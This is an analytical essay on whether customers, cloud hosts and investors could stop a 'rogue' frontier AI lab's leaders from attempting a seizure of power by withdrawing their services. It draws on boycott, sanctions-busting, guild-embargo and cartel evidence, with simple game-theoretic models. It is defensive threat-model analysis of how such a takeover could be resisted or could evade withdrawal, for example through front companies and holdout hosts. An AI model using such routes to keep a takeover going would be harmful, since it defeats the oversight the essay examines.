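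The board refused at first. On Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday OpenAI's employees released a letter saying that they might join the two men at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

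The dispute took less than five days, partly because so much of it was public. Everyone could see what the others wanted and how many employees had signed. Signing was also fairly safe, because employees could have stayed in their jobs if only a few had signed, and the board could hardly dismiss nearly everyone.

Above all, nobody had to give up money for a common cause. Bringing Altman back protected the investors' shares and the employees' share sale, and Microsoft would either keep OpenAI as a partner or hire most of its staff. Partners withdrawing from a rogue lab would have to give up money.

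Altman's partners also restored him as chief executive against the wishes of the board, the only body entitled to dismiss him. This counts against the argument that partners would restrain a lab's leaders. In a rogue lab, the board might be the first to discover the plot. If it dismissed the chief executive, he could call the accusation a misunderstanding and ask his partners to bring him back.

The comparison is partly unfair to the partners, because the board had not accused Altman of anything like a coup and explained its decision so poorly that outsiders had little reason to support it. Partners would probably respond differently to clear evidence of a plot. But they might have only a few days to judge that evidence, and believing the chief executive would save them a great deal of money.

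The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers also contacted Anthropic over the weekend. They were worried about losing their service, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence who ran the lab.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Customers are freer to leave than most of a lab's other partners. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%, came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers were committed to buying about $10.8 billion of future services, less than Anthropic's revenue in the previous three months.

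Anthropic is trying to keep its customers by offering lower prices to businesses that promise to spend a minimum amount over several years and give up the right to cancel. Under these take-or-pay contracts, a customer that stopped using the models in protest would have to keep paying the lab or break its contract.

Customers could also switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that these are only about four months behind the best closed models. On the developer platform Vercel, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, so businesses can evidently change models within months when it suits them. But Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent on Vercel. Much of the open-model traffic may therefore have been low-value work.

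A customer that can leave easily still has little reason to think that leaving will stop the lab. In *The Boycott Puzzle* (2003), Andrew John and Jill Klein called this the small-agent problem. Olson saw the same difficulty in any very large group. A business that spends $1 million a year with Anthropic provides less than 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if switching to another model takes only a few days of its engineers' time, that effort outweighs the effect it can expect to have on the lab by leaving. The temptation to free ride on other customers' departures makes the problem worse.

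John and Klein looked for motives that might lead people to boycott anyway, such as an exaggerated idea of their own influence or a wish to avoid feeling guilty. Companies may have the more practical motive of protecting themselves. A rogue lab could do great harm with a model that reads a customer's code and files, and removing the model protects the customer whatever anyone else does. Leaving for this reason isn't a withdrawal, but it would reduce the lab's revenue just as much. Customers may therefore be more likely to leave en masse out of fear than out of civic duty.

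Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to the end of September 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). That is an average of about $1.7 billion each. The lab would notice if one of them left, and five companies could arrange to leave together much more easily than thousands could. However, Anthropic hasn't named them, so they may not all know who the others are. If all five left, Anthropic would keep about three quarters of its revenue. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September, and more than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026).

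A customer boycott would also free the machines that had served those customers for other work, including a plot. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers' requests in the first half of 2026 and about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. If its computing capacity were divided in the same proportion, losing every customer would free about a fifth of it. A boycott could therefore briefly leave a lab with plenty of cash better equipped. The lab could also use the idle machines to attract new customers with lower prices.

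### Boycotts and the customers who stay

In theory, an activist does better to start by persuading customers rather than investors when other investors will very readily buy the shares being sold. Broccardo and colleagues find that boycotts and divestment work in almost the same way, since people who don't object buy more at the lower price. But someone who already holds a broad mix of shares will buy a few more at almost the same price, while a household has limited use for extra tins of beans.

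Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined which boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 won concessions. Companies were more likely to give in when the boycott drew a lot of media attention, and when their reputation or sales were already declining. King has since argued that publicity matters more than the number of people who stop buying, because companies mainly fear for their reputation.

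A company in King's study could usually protect its reputation by changing a policy, but a rogue lab's leaders would have to abandon their attempt and perhaps face prison for starting it. The closer they came to success, the less they would care about their reputation with customers. Publicity could still help by giving cloud providers and investors a public signal to act on.

A boycott can even increase sales if it provokes the company's supporters. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters called for a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that calls for a boycott dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by about 22%. Much of the increase came from first-time buyers in strongly Republican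 areas, and it disappeared within three weeks. So a visible campaign can be a poor guide to what customers do. A lab's business customers would be less likely to buy more to make a political point, but a lab accused of plotting for one political side might gain individual subscribers on that side.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The closest test so far involved a frontier lab, though not a rogue one. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because Brockman had donated to a political group supporting Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused its terms. The organisers soon claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only signed up on the website or shared the message.

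Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, provided a better measure. It estimated that 295% more Americans removed the ChatGPT app on 28 February than on the day before. American downloads of Anthropic's Claude app rose by about half that day, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Many of those who left ChatGPT presumably went to Claude, though the figures don't follow individual users. Some people may have downloaded Claude only because it was in the news, and removing an app doesn't cancel a paid subscription.

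The campaign showed how fast consumers can switch when the alternative is free and takes a minute to install. But OpenAI kept growing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second. They made up 8.5% of weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion for the year, 16% above its previous forecast.

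Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but this is little evidence of the boycott's effect, because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses. OpenAI might have grown faster if nobody had left. Still, eight months after the surge in removals, the boycott had caused no visible shortfall in OpenAI's sales.

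## What sanctions-busting shows about those who stay

Hardly anyone has tried to cut off a frontier lab, but governments have sanctioned whole countries for decades. A country under sanctions is in much the same position as a lab that has lost some of its partners, because both need to replace suppliers and buyers. Sanctions-busting is trade or aid from third parties that makes up for what the target has lost. In the condition for a successful withdrawal, it corresponds to b, the capacity that other hosts backfill.

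### Profit and politics

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of American sanctions, divides sanctions-busters by motive. Some trade with the target because sanctions have made the trade unusually profitable. Private companies do most of this, though their governments may protect them. Others are governments that give the target aid because they want the sanctions to fail, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Aid is expensive, so Early expects it only from a government with a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable trade that would serve the same purpose. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had already called such patrons "black knights" in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, first published in 1985.

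Early opens with a case of trade for profit. In the spring of 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Iran then sold natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira and used the lira to buy gold, which the sanctions didn't cover. Turkey's gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After bad publicity, the trade moved to Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where a traveller could legally bring in 50 kilograms of gold per visit. Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August, and couriers took most of it through the passenger lounge of Istanbul's airport. Turkey and the UAE were both military allies of the United States.

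Early tested his theory on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Previous researchers had recorded only whether a target got any outside help, but he measured how much trade and aid it received over the course of each case. A single country that traded heavily with the target could greatly reduce the chance that the sanctions would succeed. Growing aid to the target also reduced that chance, and sudden cuts in aid increased it.

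The countries most likely to profit from sanctions-busting had large, open economies, were close to the target and already traded with it. They were also more likely to be American allies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Early found that the UAE's trade with Iran grew faster after the UAE formed a defence alliance with the United States in 1994, because the alliance gave Emirati traders political cover. A hyperscaler that ran a government's computer systems might count on similar protection if it kept supplying a rogue lab.

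Sanctions-busting may partly result from sanctions failing, as well as cause them to fail. American sanctions that failed lasted almost nine years on average, which gave traders plenty of time to move in. Early tracks each case over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The low success rate of sanctions also doesn't apply directly to a withdrawal. Early cites estimates that sanctions achieve their aims 23% to 34% of the time, where success means the government gives in. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after Soviet aid ended, but its government survived. A withdrawal works if it leaves a lab's leaders with too little computing capacity, even if they don't change their minds.

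Those who keep trading with a sanctioned target need not sympathise with it, and the same could be true of a lab's cloud providers. Dubai's merchants wanted the profit, and Early argues elsewhere that harsher sanctions bring higher returns to anyone who keeps trading. A lab might also find a black knight, such as a foreign government that wanted the lab's leaders in power and would lose money to pay for their computing.

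### Whether a larger coalition works better

Early statistical studies found that sanctions with broad international support succeeded no more often than others, and sometimes less often, even though more sanctioning countries should do more damage. One explanation is that governments look for allies mainly in difficult cases, which would probably have failed anyway.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin argued that to form such a coalition, the leading country has to convince the others that it won't abandon them, which it can do by accepting heavy costs itself. She also argued that international institutions help by tying sanctions to other issues the members care about. Early cites her for the view that powerful states have to coerce much of the cooperation they get. One of her cases is the European Community's ban on imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands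 in April 1982. Britain's partners had little stake in the islands, but they needed to settle farm prices and budget payments with Britain. Italy and Ireland dropped out in May, and the other members kept the ban until the war ended in June.

Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) found evidence that broad coalitions did badly because they broke up as members went back to trading, rather than because members wanted different things and so bargained poorly with the target. Coalitions assembled for a single dispute tended to fall apart, while those backed by an international organisation held together better.

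Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan then questioned whether there was a puzzle. Their *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) used a newer and much larger collection of cases, including many minor disputes, and found that sanctions by several countries worked more often than sanctions by one. The disagreement is therefore partly about which cases to count. Neither result suggests that a large coalition can ignore the suppliers outside it. Withdrawal by three cloud providers can achieve less than withdrawal by two if the third departure prompts a newcomer with a lot of spare capacity to serve the lab.

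Hosts that left a rogue lab would almost certainly form the kind of coalition that Drezner found fragile. They would have come together within days, for one purpose, and with no organisation to check that each kept to the agreement.

### How a merchant guild kept its members in line

Medieval merchants had to solve this problem without a government to help them. A ruler could promise foreign traders safety and then rob them, or let his subjects do it. The traders could seldom fight back, so their main threat was to stay away and stop paying him taxes. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast worked out when this threat would restrain him in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), and a later version, Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model in detail.

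Suppose that with n merchants, a city's yearly trade is worth 2n − n²/100. Trade peaks at 100, when there are 100 merchants. The city takes 10 of this in tax and spends 5 on protecting the merchants, which leaves a profit of 5. If the city values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, all its future profits are worth 20 today.

The city saves 0.5 by failing to protect ten merchants. If only those ten stay away afterwards, trade falls from 100 to 99 and the city loses 0.2 in future profits, so it still gains. Greif and his co-authors prove that this is a general problem. When trade is at its most valuable, the last few merchants add almost nothing to its value, so a ruler loses very little if they leave. If they tell their friends, a few more merchants may stay away, but that loss is also too small to deter the ruler.

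A guild could make the threat larger by calling every merchant away. A complete embargo is a sufficient threat if

c ≤ γ(τ − c)

where τ is the tax and c the cost of protection, each per unit of trade, and γ is today's value of receiving 1 in every future year. In the example c is 0.05, τ is 0.10 and γ is 4, so the condition holds easily.

But the merchants have a reason to go back. As others leave, each merchant who still trades becomes more valuable to the city, which then has good reason to protect him and can even offer him a lower tax. He can trade safely during the embargo as long as

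e ≥ c / [γ(τ − c)]

where e is the percentage by which trade grows when the number of merchants grows by 1%. The right-hand side is 0.25 in the example, and the condition holds for up to 85 merchants. The table shows what the city loses if it robs ten merchants and the guild then calls an embargo.

| Merchants who keep trading | Yearly trade | Future profit the city loses | What the city saves by not protecting ten |
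|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 85 | About 98 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

If half the merchants stayed away, the city would still be worse off for robbing anyone. But if 85 go back, the city comes out slightly ahead. The guild therefore needs a way to punish members who break the embargo. Many guilds had one, because they controlled trade in their home towns and could take away a member's right to share in it.

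The German Hansa, a league of trading towns, embargoed Bruges in 1358 after the city refused to compensate German merchants for losses in a war between England and France. The league threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering trading privileges to Kampen, a non-member, and Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges gave in.

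Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, doubt that fear of expulsion made the towns comply with embargoes. The Hanseatic League expelled Bremen in 1284 for refusing to join an embargo on Norway, and Bremen's merchants traded successfully without the league for the next 74 years. In 1388 the Prussian towns stayed out of an embargo on Flanders, and the league chose not to expel them.

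Their own explanation is that guilds demanded compensation for the merchants a city had wronged and lifted the embargo once the city paid. A city could then regain all its trade by settling, which it preferred to building up trade with a few embargo-breakers. It therefore had little reason not to rob the embargo-breakers in the meantime. Merchants who expected to be robbed had no reason to break the embargo, so the guild didn't need to punish anyone.

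Neither mechanism would work well against a rogue lab, because both depend on a ruler who expects to need the merchants for many years. If a lab's leaders expect to need their hosts for only another six months, γ is close to zero and the threat of losing future business means little to them. They also couldn't settle the dispute with a payment, as Bruges did. The hosts would have no guild, and none of them depends on the others for its right to do business at home, so they couldn't impose a comparable loss on a host that resumed business with the lab.

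### Western companies in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments, journalists and campaigners pressed Western companies to leave the country. *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (Evenett and Pisani, 2023) counts how many companies from the European Union (EU) and the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had given up a Russian subsidiary. IMD, the Swiss business school where Pisani teaches, says 1,404 of these companies had 2,405 active subsidiaries in Russia when the invasion began. By late November 2022, about 120 companies, or 8.5%, had divested at least one of these subsidiaries.

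American companies left Russia more often than European ones, but even they had completely given up fewer than 18% of their subsidiaries there. The companies that left employed 15.3% of the whole group's Russian staff but earned only 6.5% of its profits. Companies with more to lose were apparently more reluctant to leave, which is consistent with weighing the cost.

The paper had not been peer reviewed, as The Moscow Times' *Only 8.5% of Western Firms Have Left Russia* (2023) noted. A research group at Yale counted more than 1,000 companies that had "curtailed operations", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies*. The totals differed because the paper counted divestments, while Yale included companies that had only reduced their business. A company that stopped all deliveries but still owned an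 idle factory hadn't divested, although it had done what a withdrawing host would do.

Later counts didn't show a mass departure either. The Kyiv School of Economics tracked a larger group of foreign companies and found that roughly a tenth had left completely two years after the invasion. By then Russia had made leaving much more expensive. Sellers needed official permission, had to accept less than half of what their business was worth and had to pay the state. Some companies that stayed would probably have left at a fairer price. A lab could also make leaving expensive by writing large cancellation penalties into its contracts.

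Chinese carmakers gained from the departures, increasing their share of new car sales in Russia from under 10% before the war to over 50% by the second half of 2023. When the French carmaker Renault left, it sold its Moscow factory to the city for one rouble. Within months the factory was assembling cars from Chinese parts under an old Soviet brand name.

The replacement took time, though. Russians bought about 1.67 million new cars in 2021 but only about 690,000 in 2022, and sales didn't come close to their old level again until 2024. A lab whose plans depended on getting computing capacity within weeks couldn't wait two years, as Russia could for cars. But computing capacity is easier to replace than cars, because a carmaker has to ship its cars and find dealers to sell them, while a host with idle machines only has to give the lab access.

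### The request not to replace Micron in China

In 2023 the United States reportedly asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill the gap in supply if China banned Micron, an American maker of memory chips (Korea Times, 2023). China was investigating Micron at the time, in what looked like retaliation for American restrictions on China's chip industry. According to KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers*, the request was the first known of its kind to an ally in the chip dispute.

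Micron was losing customers against its will rather than withdrawing, but its market was as concentrated as the one for a lab's computing. ChannelNews' *US Voices “Serious Concerns” Over China’s Micron Ban* gives Samsung 40.7% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, SK Hynix 28.8% and Micron 26.4%. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Decoding Beijing's intentions behind Micron chip ban* argued that Chinese manufacturers couldn't replace Micron alone and that the two Korean companies were the only foreign ones that could. If both had refused to replace Micron's supply, the effect on China would have been noticeable.

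In May 2023, China barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure. South Korea's government decided not to encourage its companies to take Micron's sales, according to an unnamed source in BusinessMirror's *South Korea to avoid cashing in on China's US chipmaker ban* (2023). Washington had some power over the companies, which needed American licences to keep running their factories in China. But China was their largest market, and it had previously punished South Korea for accepting an American missile-defence system. Jo (2023), in *Is China feeling pressure from its own ban against Micron?*, reported that a Chinese state newspaper wrote it would be "natural" for Korean companies to fill part of the gap.

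Samsung's sales in China rose by 53.8% in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won (about $46 billion), according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). SK Hynix's sales there rose by 122% in the first half of 2024, as Che reported in *China spends big on Samsung, SK Hynix chips in first half*.

The figures don't prove that the companies ignored the request. Samsung's total includes phones and televisions. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) attributes the growth to Chinese consumer subsidies and a general recovery in the memory market, and TrendForce's *Samsung & SK Hynix Post Strong 2024 Sales in China* (2025) says Chinese manufacturers were also stockpiling chips in case of new tariffs. Sales might therefore have risen almost as much without the ban.

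Later evidence on data centres is more direct. Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) reported that Micron would stop supplying data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ban. Samsung and SK Hynix had benefited, as had two Chinese manufacturers, YMTC and CXMT, which were expanding quickly with government support. So the customers did find other suppliers. Even if the Korean companies had held back completely, some of the market would have gone to Chinese manufacturers, which Washington could not have asked to do the same.

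### Why banks obeyed when traders did not

Secondary sanctions penalize third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target, rather than just asking them to stop. A 2010 American law allowed the Treasury to bar foreign banks that did significant business with certain Iranian banks from holding accounts at American banks. Large banks need those accounts to make payments in dollars. A bank that might have earned a few million dollars a year from Iranian customers now risked losing most of its international business, and many banks stopped doing business with Iran altogether.

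The threat worked partly because a bank no longer had to guess what other banks would do. Suppose a government in the four-host example, where leaving costs 10, could credibly threaten a fine of 15 for any host that stayed. Each host would then do better by leaving, however many others left, so "nobody leaves" would no longer be an equilibrium. The fine would still be just enough to make every host leave if hosts could also earn 4 from backfilling.

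In Early's account, American policy changes between 2006 and 2013 began to reduce the sanctions-busting that had gone on in the UAE since 1979. New penalties for trading precious metals with Iran also curbed Turkey's part in the gold scheme. He expected Iran to find other methods, and thought that stopping traders in one country often left the business to traders in another.

Secondary sanctions also do little to a bank with little American business to lose. In 2012 the Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system, but Kunlun did little business in dollars and kept handling payments for Iranian oil. Something similar happened after December 2023, when the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Large Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were lower than a year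 earlier. But smaller banks and middlemen took over much of the payment business, and exports for the whole year still rose by about 4%.

A host like Amazon, with millions of other customers, would be as exposed to such a threat as a large bank. A small host that got almost all its revenue from the rogue lab would be less exposed, much like Kunlun. The threat also has to come from someone who controls something the hosts need. A government could make it, unless the lab's leaders have won that government over. Nvidia might also be able to, since it could refuse to sell its next chips to any host that took the lab in, but it would risk its own sales by doing so.

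### How a contest with a lab would differ

Most sanctions-busters had little to lose if the sanctions failed. Dubai's merchants, for example, could trade with Iran without helping it take over Dubai. In the four-host example, H is the loss a host would suffer if the target won. For these traders H was close to zero, so staying was the obvious choice even for one who could have made the sanctions work by leaving. A host that was sure the lab was plotting to take over the host's own country would have a much larger H. The record of sanctions therefore probably exaggerates how many such hosts would stay, though it is a better guide to foreign hosts and to those that don't believe the reports of a plot.

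A lab also has far fewer alternative suppliers than Iran had. Iran could deal with thousands of traders in dozens of countries, and more than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated in Dubai alone. Only a few companies could supply the computing capacity a frontier lab needs, and the others could probably identify any host that suddenly took on so much work. That makes backfilling easier to monitor and punish, though one holdout with enough idle machines could still rescue the lab.

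Nobody can smuggle in a data centre the way Turkish couriers could carry tons of gold in their hand luggage, so the lab would be limited to machines that already exist. But it could use those machines from anywhere. It could rent them through front companies, much as American firms used Dubai to get round their own government's sanctions on Iran, and the host might not know whose work it was running.

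The effect of time is harder to judge, because a short contest leaves less time both to find replacements and to organize a withdrawal. Iran's gold trade took a few months to grow after the SWIFT ban, and Chinese carmakers needed more than a year to take half the Russian market. Replacements this slow would come too late for a lab that would run out of computing capacity within weeks. But hosts would also have very little time to agree on anything, as would a government to draft penalties and convince everyone that it will use them. The European Community's ban on Argentine imports lasted about ten weeks and mostly held, even though two of the ten members dropped out. But the Community had existed for 25 years, and its members were already meeting regularly about other things.

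## What cartels show about promises not to supply

The ban on Argentine imports was an agreement among governments. Competing companies make similar promises when they form a cartel and agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Hosts that had agreed not to serve a rogue lab would be tempted to break the agreement, as cartel members are, because each would do best if it broke the promise while the others kept it.

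Some cartels have refused to supply a particular company. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes how makers of electrical carbon products refused in 1992 to sell graphite to an East German competitor that had entered the international market. They also undercut its prices with every customer.

They did this to protect their profits, though. A cartel's members sell less and earn more, whereas a host that withdraws loses money and gets only a lower risk of a seizure. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to at least three cartels in the 1990s. In 1999, after the authorities had uncovered the one in vitamins, it confessed to a second, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large competitor, had refused to join. It didn't mention the third, whose two members controlled the whole world market. If companies keep such promises only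 while they profit from them, hosts would need another reason to keep theirs.

### Why a cartel's members keep their word

Economists usually explain a lasting cartel by assuming that its members expect to keep doing business for years. Suppose n equal companies share a market that yields a monopoly profit of Π in each period, so each earns Π/n while they all charge the monopoly price. A company that cheats by charging slightly less wins every customer and earns almost all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices permanently, and no company makes a profit after that.

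Let the discount factor δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. A company that always keeps its word earns Π/n now, δΠ/n next time, δ²Π/n after that and so on, a total of Π/[n(1 − δ)]. Cheating brings in Π. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Levenstein and Suslow's earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), explains why larger groups find it harder to sustain collusion. Each company's share of the monopoly profit shrinks as the group grows, but a company that cheats can still take the whole market. Two companies need a discount factor (the value they place on next period's profit relative to this period's) of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9.

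A period here is the time from one contract to the next. If $1 next year is worth $0.90 today, four hosts can cooperate when contracts come up every year, since δ is 0.9, which is above 0.75. When contracts come up every three years, δ is 0.9³, or 0.729, and cooperation fails. The longest period that allows cooperation is about two years and nine months. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Amazon run for five and seven years, which is far too long by this calculation. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed or enlarged a deal with some host every few months in 2025 and 2026, so periods will be short as long as the labs keep expanding.

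An unusually large contract, like a long wait between contracts, can make cheating profitable. With yearly contracts, each of the four hosts expects future profits worth 2.25Π today from keeping the agreement, and it gains 0.75Π by cheating on an ordinary contract. If one contract is more than three times the normal size, the gain from cheating on it exceeds those future profits.

American makers of electrical equipment ran into this problem in the 1950s. Switchgear orders were small and frequent, so the companies shared them out with a "phases of the moon" formula that let a different company win every two weeks. A single order for a turbine generator could equal a year's sales, so no formula worked, and the conspirators had to keep talking to one another. A frontier lab's contracts are more like the orders for turbine generators.

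### Punishment that comes too late

The calculation assumes that the companies will still be competing after one of them cheats. A successful seizure could end normal competition, and the other hosts could then no longer punish one that had broken its promise. The table gives the figures for four hosts, with Π set at 1. The last column shows how likely a successful seizure can be before cheating pays for a host that can't affect the outcome.

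| Time between contracts | Gain from cheating | Value today of future profits | Highest chance of a seizure at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 | 2.25 | 67% |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 1.07 | 30% |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 0.67 | It fails even at 0% |

Something like this happened in the market for bromine. Dow Chemical, an American company, had agreed with German producers on which regions each side would supply. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and it began selling in their regions.

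Hosts also can't punish a cheat the way a cartel does, by going back to competition, because they already compete for labs' business and have no monopoly profits to lose. They would need another penalty, such as refusing to work with the cheat on other projects.

Suppose that in the four-host example, where leaving costs 10, the hosts could impose a loss of 15 on any host that stayed, but only after the lab had been defeated. A host that expected the other three to leave would now leave too, because staying would cost it more than leaving. A host that expected nobody else to leave would still stay, since the lab would win and the host would never be punished. The tipping point would remain at about 20%. Later punishment by other hosts could therefore prevent free riding, but, unlike a government fine, it wouldn't change the decisions of hosts that stay because they expect the lab to win.

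### Cheating that is hard to detect

Members can also cheat in secret. Stigler (1964) argued that this was the main danger to a cartel, and treated policing an agreement as a problem of information. A member can keep to the official price in public and quietly offer some customers a discount. The others see only that they have lost some business, which might be bad luck.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares cartel members trying to detect cheating to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, about one player in twelve would lose that many or more. If the player lost 400 rounds in 1,000, the die would almost certainly be unfair, but by then the player would have lost a lot of money. Hosts trying to stop a lab might not have time to wait for evidence that strong.

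In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter reversed Stigler's argument with a model in which a price war can be a sign that a cartel is working. As Levenstein and Suslow's survey explains, members in this model can't see what the others produce, so they start a price war whenever the price falls too far. The threat of a price war deters cheating. But the price sometimes falls because customers are buying less, and members must start a price war even then, because if they made exceptions, cheating would become safe.

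This remedy would be dangerous for hosts, because a cartel can recover from a price war but the hosts might not get a second chance to stop the lab. Suppose three hosts have left and the lab is still running a month later. One of the three may be supplying it secretly, a newcomer may have taken over the work, or the lab may need less capacity than they thought. Under Green and Porter's rule, all three would go back to supplying the lab to punish a member that might have done nothing wrong.

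Real cartels seldom rely on price wars either. American sugar refiners let an accused member prove its innocence before their trade association, the Sugar Institute, and usually either ignored cheating or matched the lower price. Of the 81 international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied, only 19% punished members for cheating. Those that did were about four times as likely as the others to break up on their own in any given year, though quarrels among members may have led to both the punishments and the break-ups.

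### Whether booms make cheating more tempting

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that cheating is most tempting in a boom, when a member can win unusually large sales today and risks losing only ordinary ones later. The cartel has to lower its price during the boom to make cheating less attractive. Hosts couldn't make this adjustment, because they would have promised to sell the lab nothing. A desperate lab could also tempt one host as a boom would, by offering it several times the usual price.

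Later work limits the argument. If a boom this year makes a boom next year more likely, members who cheat during a boom also have more to lose, and the cartel is at greater risk in slumps. Levenstein and Suslow report that Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak found price wars more likely during slumps in industries where capacity is expensive and often fully used. Data centres fit that description. During a shortage like that of late 2026, hosts would also have few spare machines to cheat with.

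The evidence is mixed on whether cartels weaken in booms or in slumps. Tin and steel cartels fell apart in the depression of the early 1890s, while a study of German cartels before the First World War found that successful members tired of the restrictions when business improved. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of the business cycle on the 81 cartels they studied.

### How long cartels last

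Many cartels don't collapse quickly, although Stigler's argument suggests they should. The 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, all convicted by American or European authorities since 1990, lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a maximum of 29. Fewer than one in ten lasted two years or less.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
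| Other action by the authorities, including on tips from whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| An investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating ended only six of the 81 cartels, though it went on in many others without destroying them. Levenstein and Suslow also count a confession as defection, since the member chooses to give up the cartel. On that view, members' own choices ended at least 23 cartels.

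Cheating plays a larger part in other samples. In the international studies that Levenstein and Suslow's survey compares, cheating and disagreement together account for 24% to 59% of break-ups. The survey's own 19 case studies cover 50 periods of cooperation. Competition from newcomers ended just over a third of these, failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth.

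These figures suggest that competitors can sometimes keep a promise to hold back supply. A withdrawal might also need to last only a few months to stop a lab that was running out of computing capacity. Even one of the shortest-lived cartels in the sample, in the pesticide aluminium phosphide, lasted eleven months before a producer's low prices destroyed it.

But the averages probably overstate how long cartels last. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, warn that discovered cartels may not be typical. A cartel that fell apart in a few weeks would seldom attract an investigation. Across the older studies in the survey, average durations ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and many cartels collapsed within a year.

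The averages also leave out the time it takes to reach an agreement. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before they formed a cartel in 1894. They formed a better one in 1906, with a stronger trade association, and it lasted 50 years. Cartels with previous experience tend to last longer, but hosts would be trying for the first time and might have only days to agree.

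### Which of their strengths hosts share

Levenstein and Suslow found no significant link between the number of members in a cartel and its risk of breaking up, and they say that every comparable study found the same. In theory, having few hosts should help, because the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n is easier to meet in small groups, and the average cartel in the sample had only 7.4 members. Most of the cartels were in highly concentrated industries, so the sample may not vary enough to show an effect. Even so, the finding gives no reason to think that four hosts would hold together much better than eight.

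Monitoring gave a similar result. It had no significant effect on cartels' survival, but this may be because nearly every cartel that needed it used it. In about 80% of the cartels, members exchanged sales or price data to check on one another, and some cartels hired outsiders to do it. Makers of insulated pipes had auditors certify their sales, and several European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a company in Zurich.

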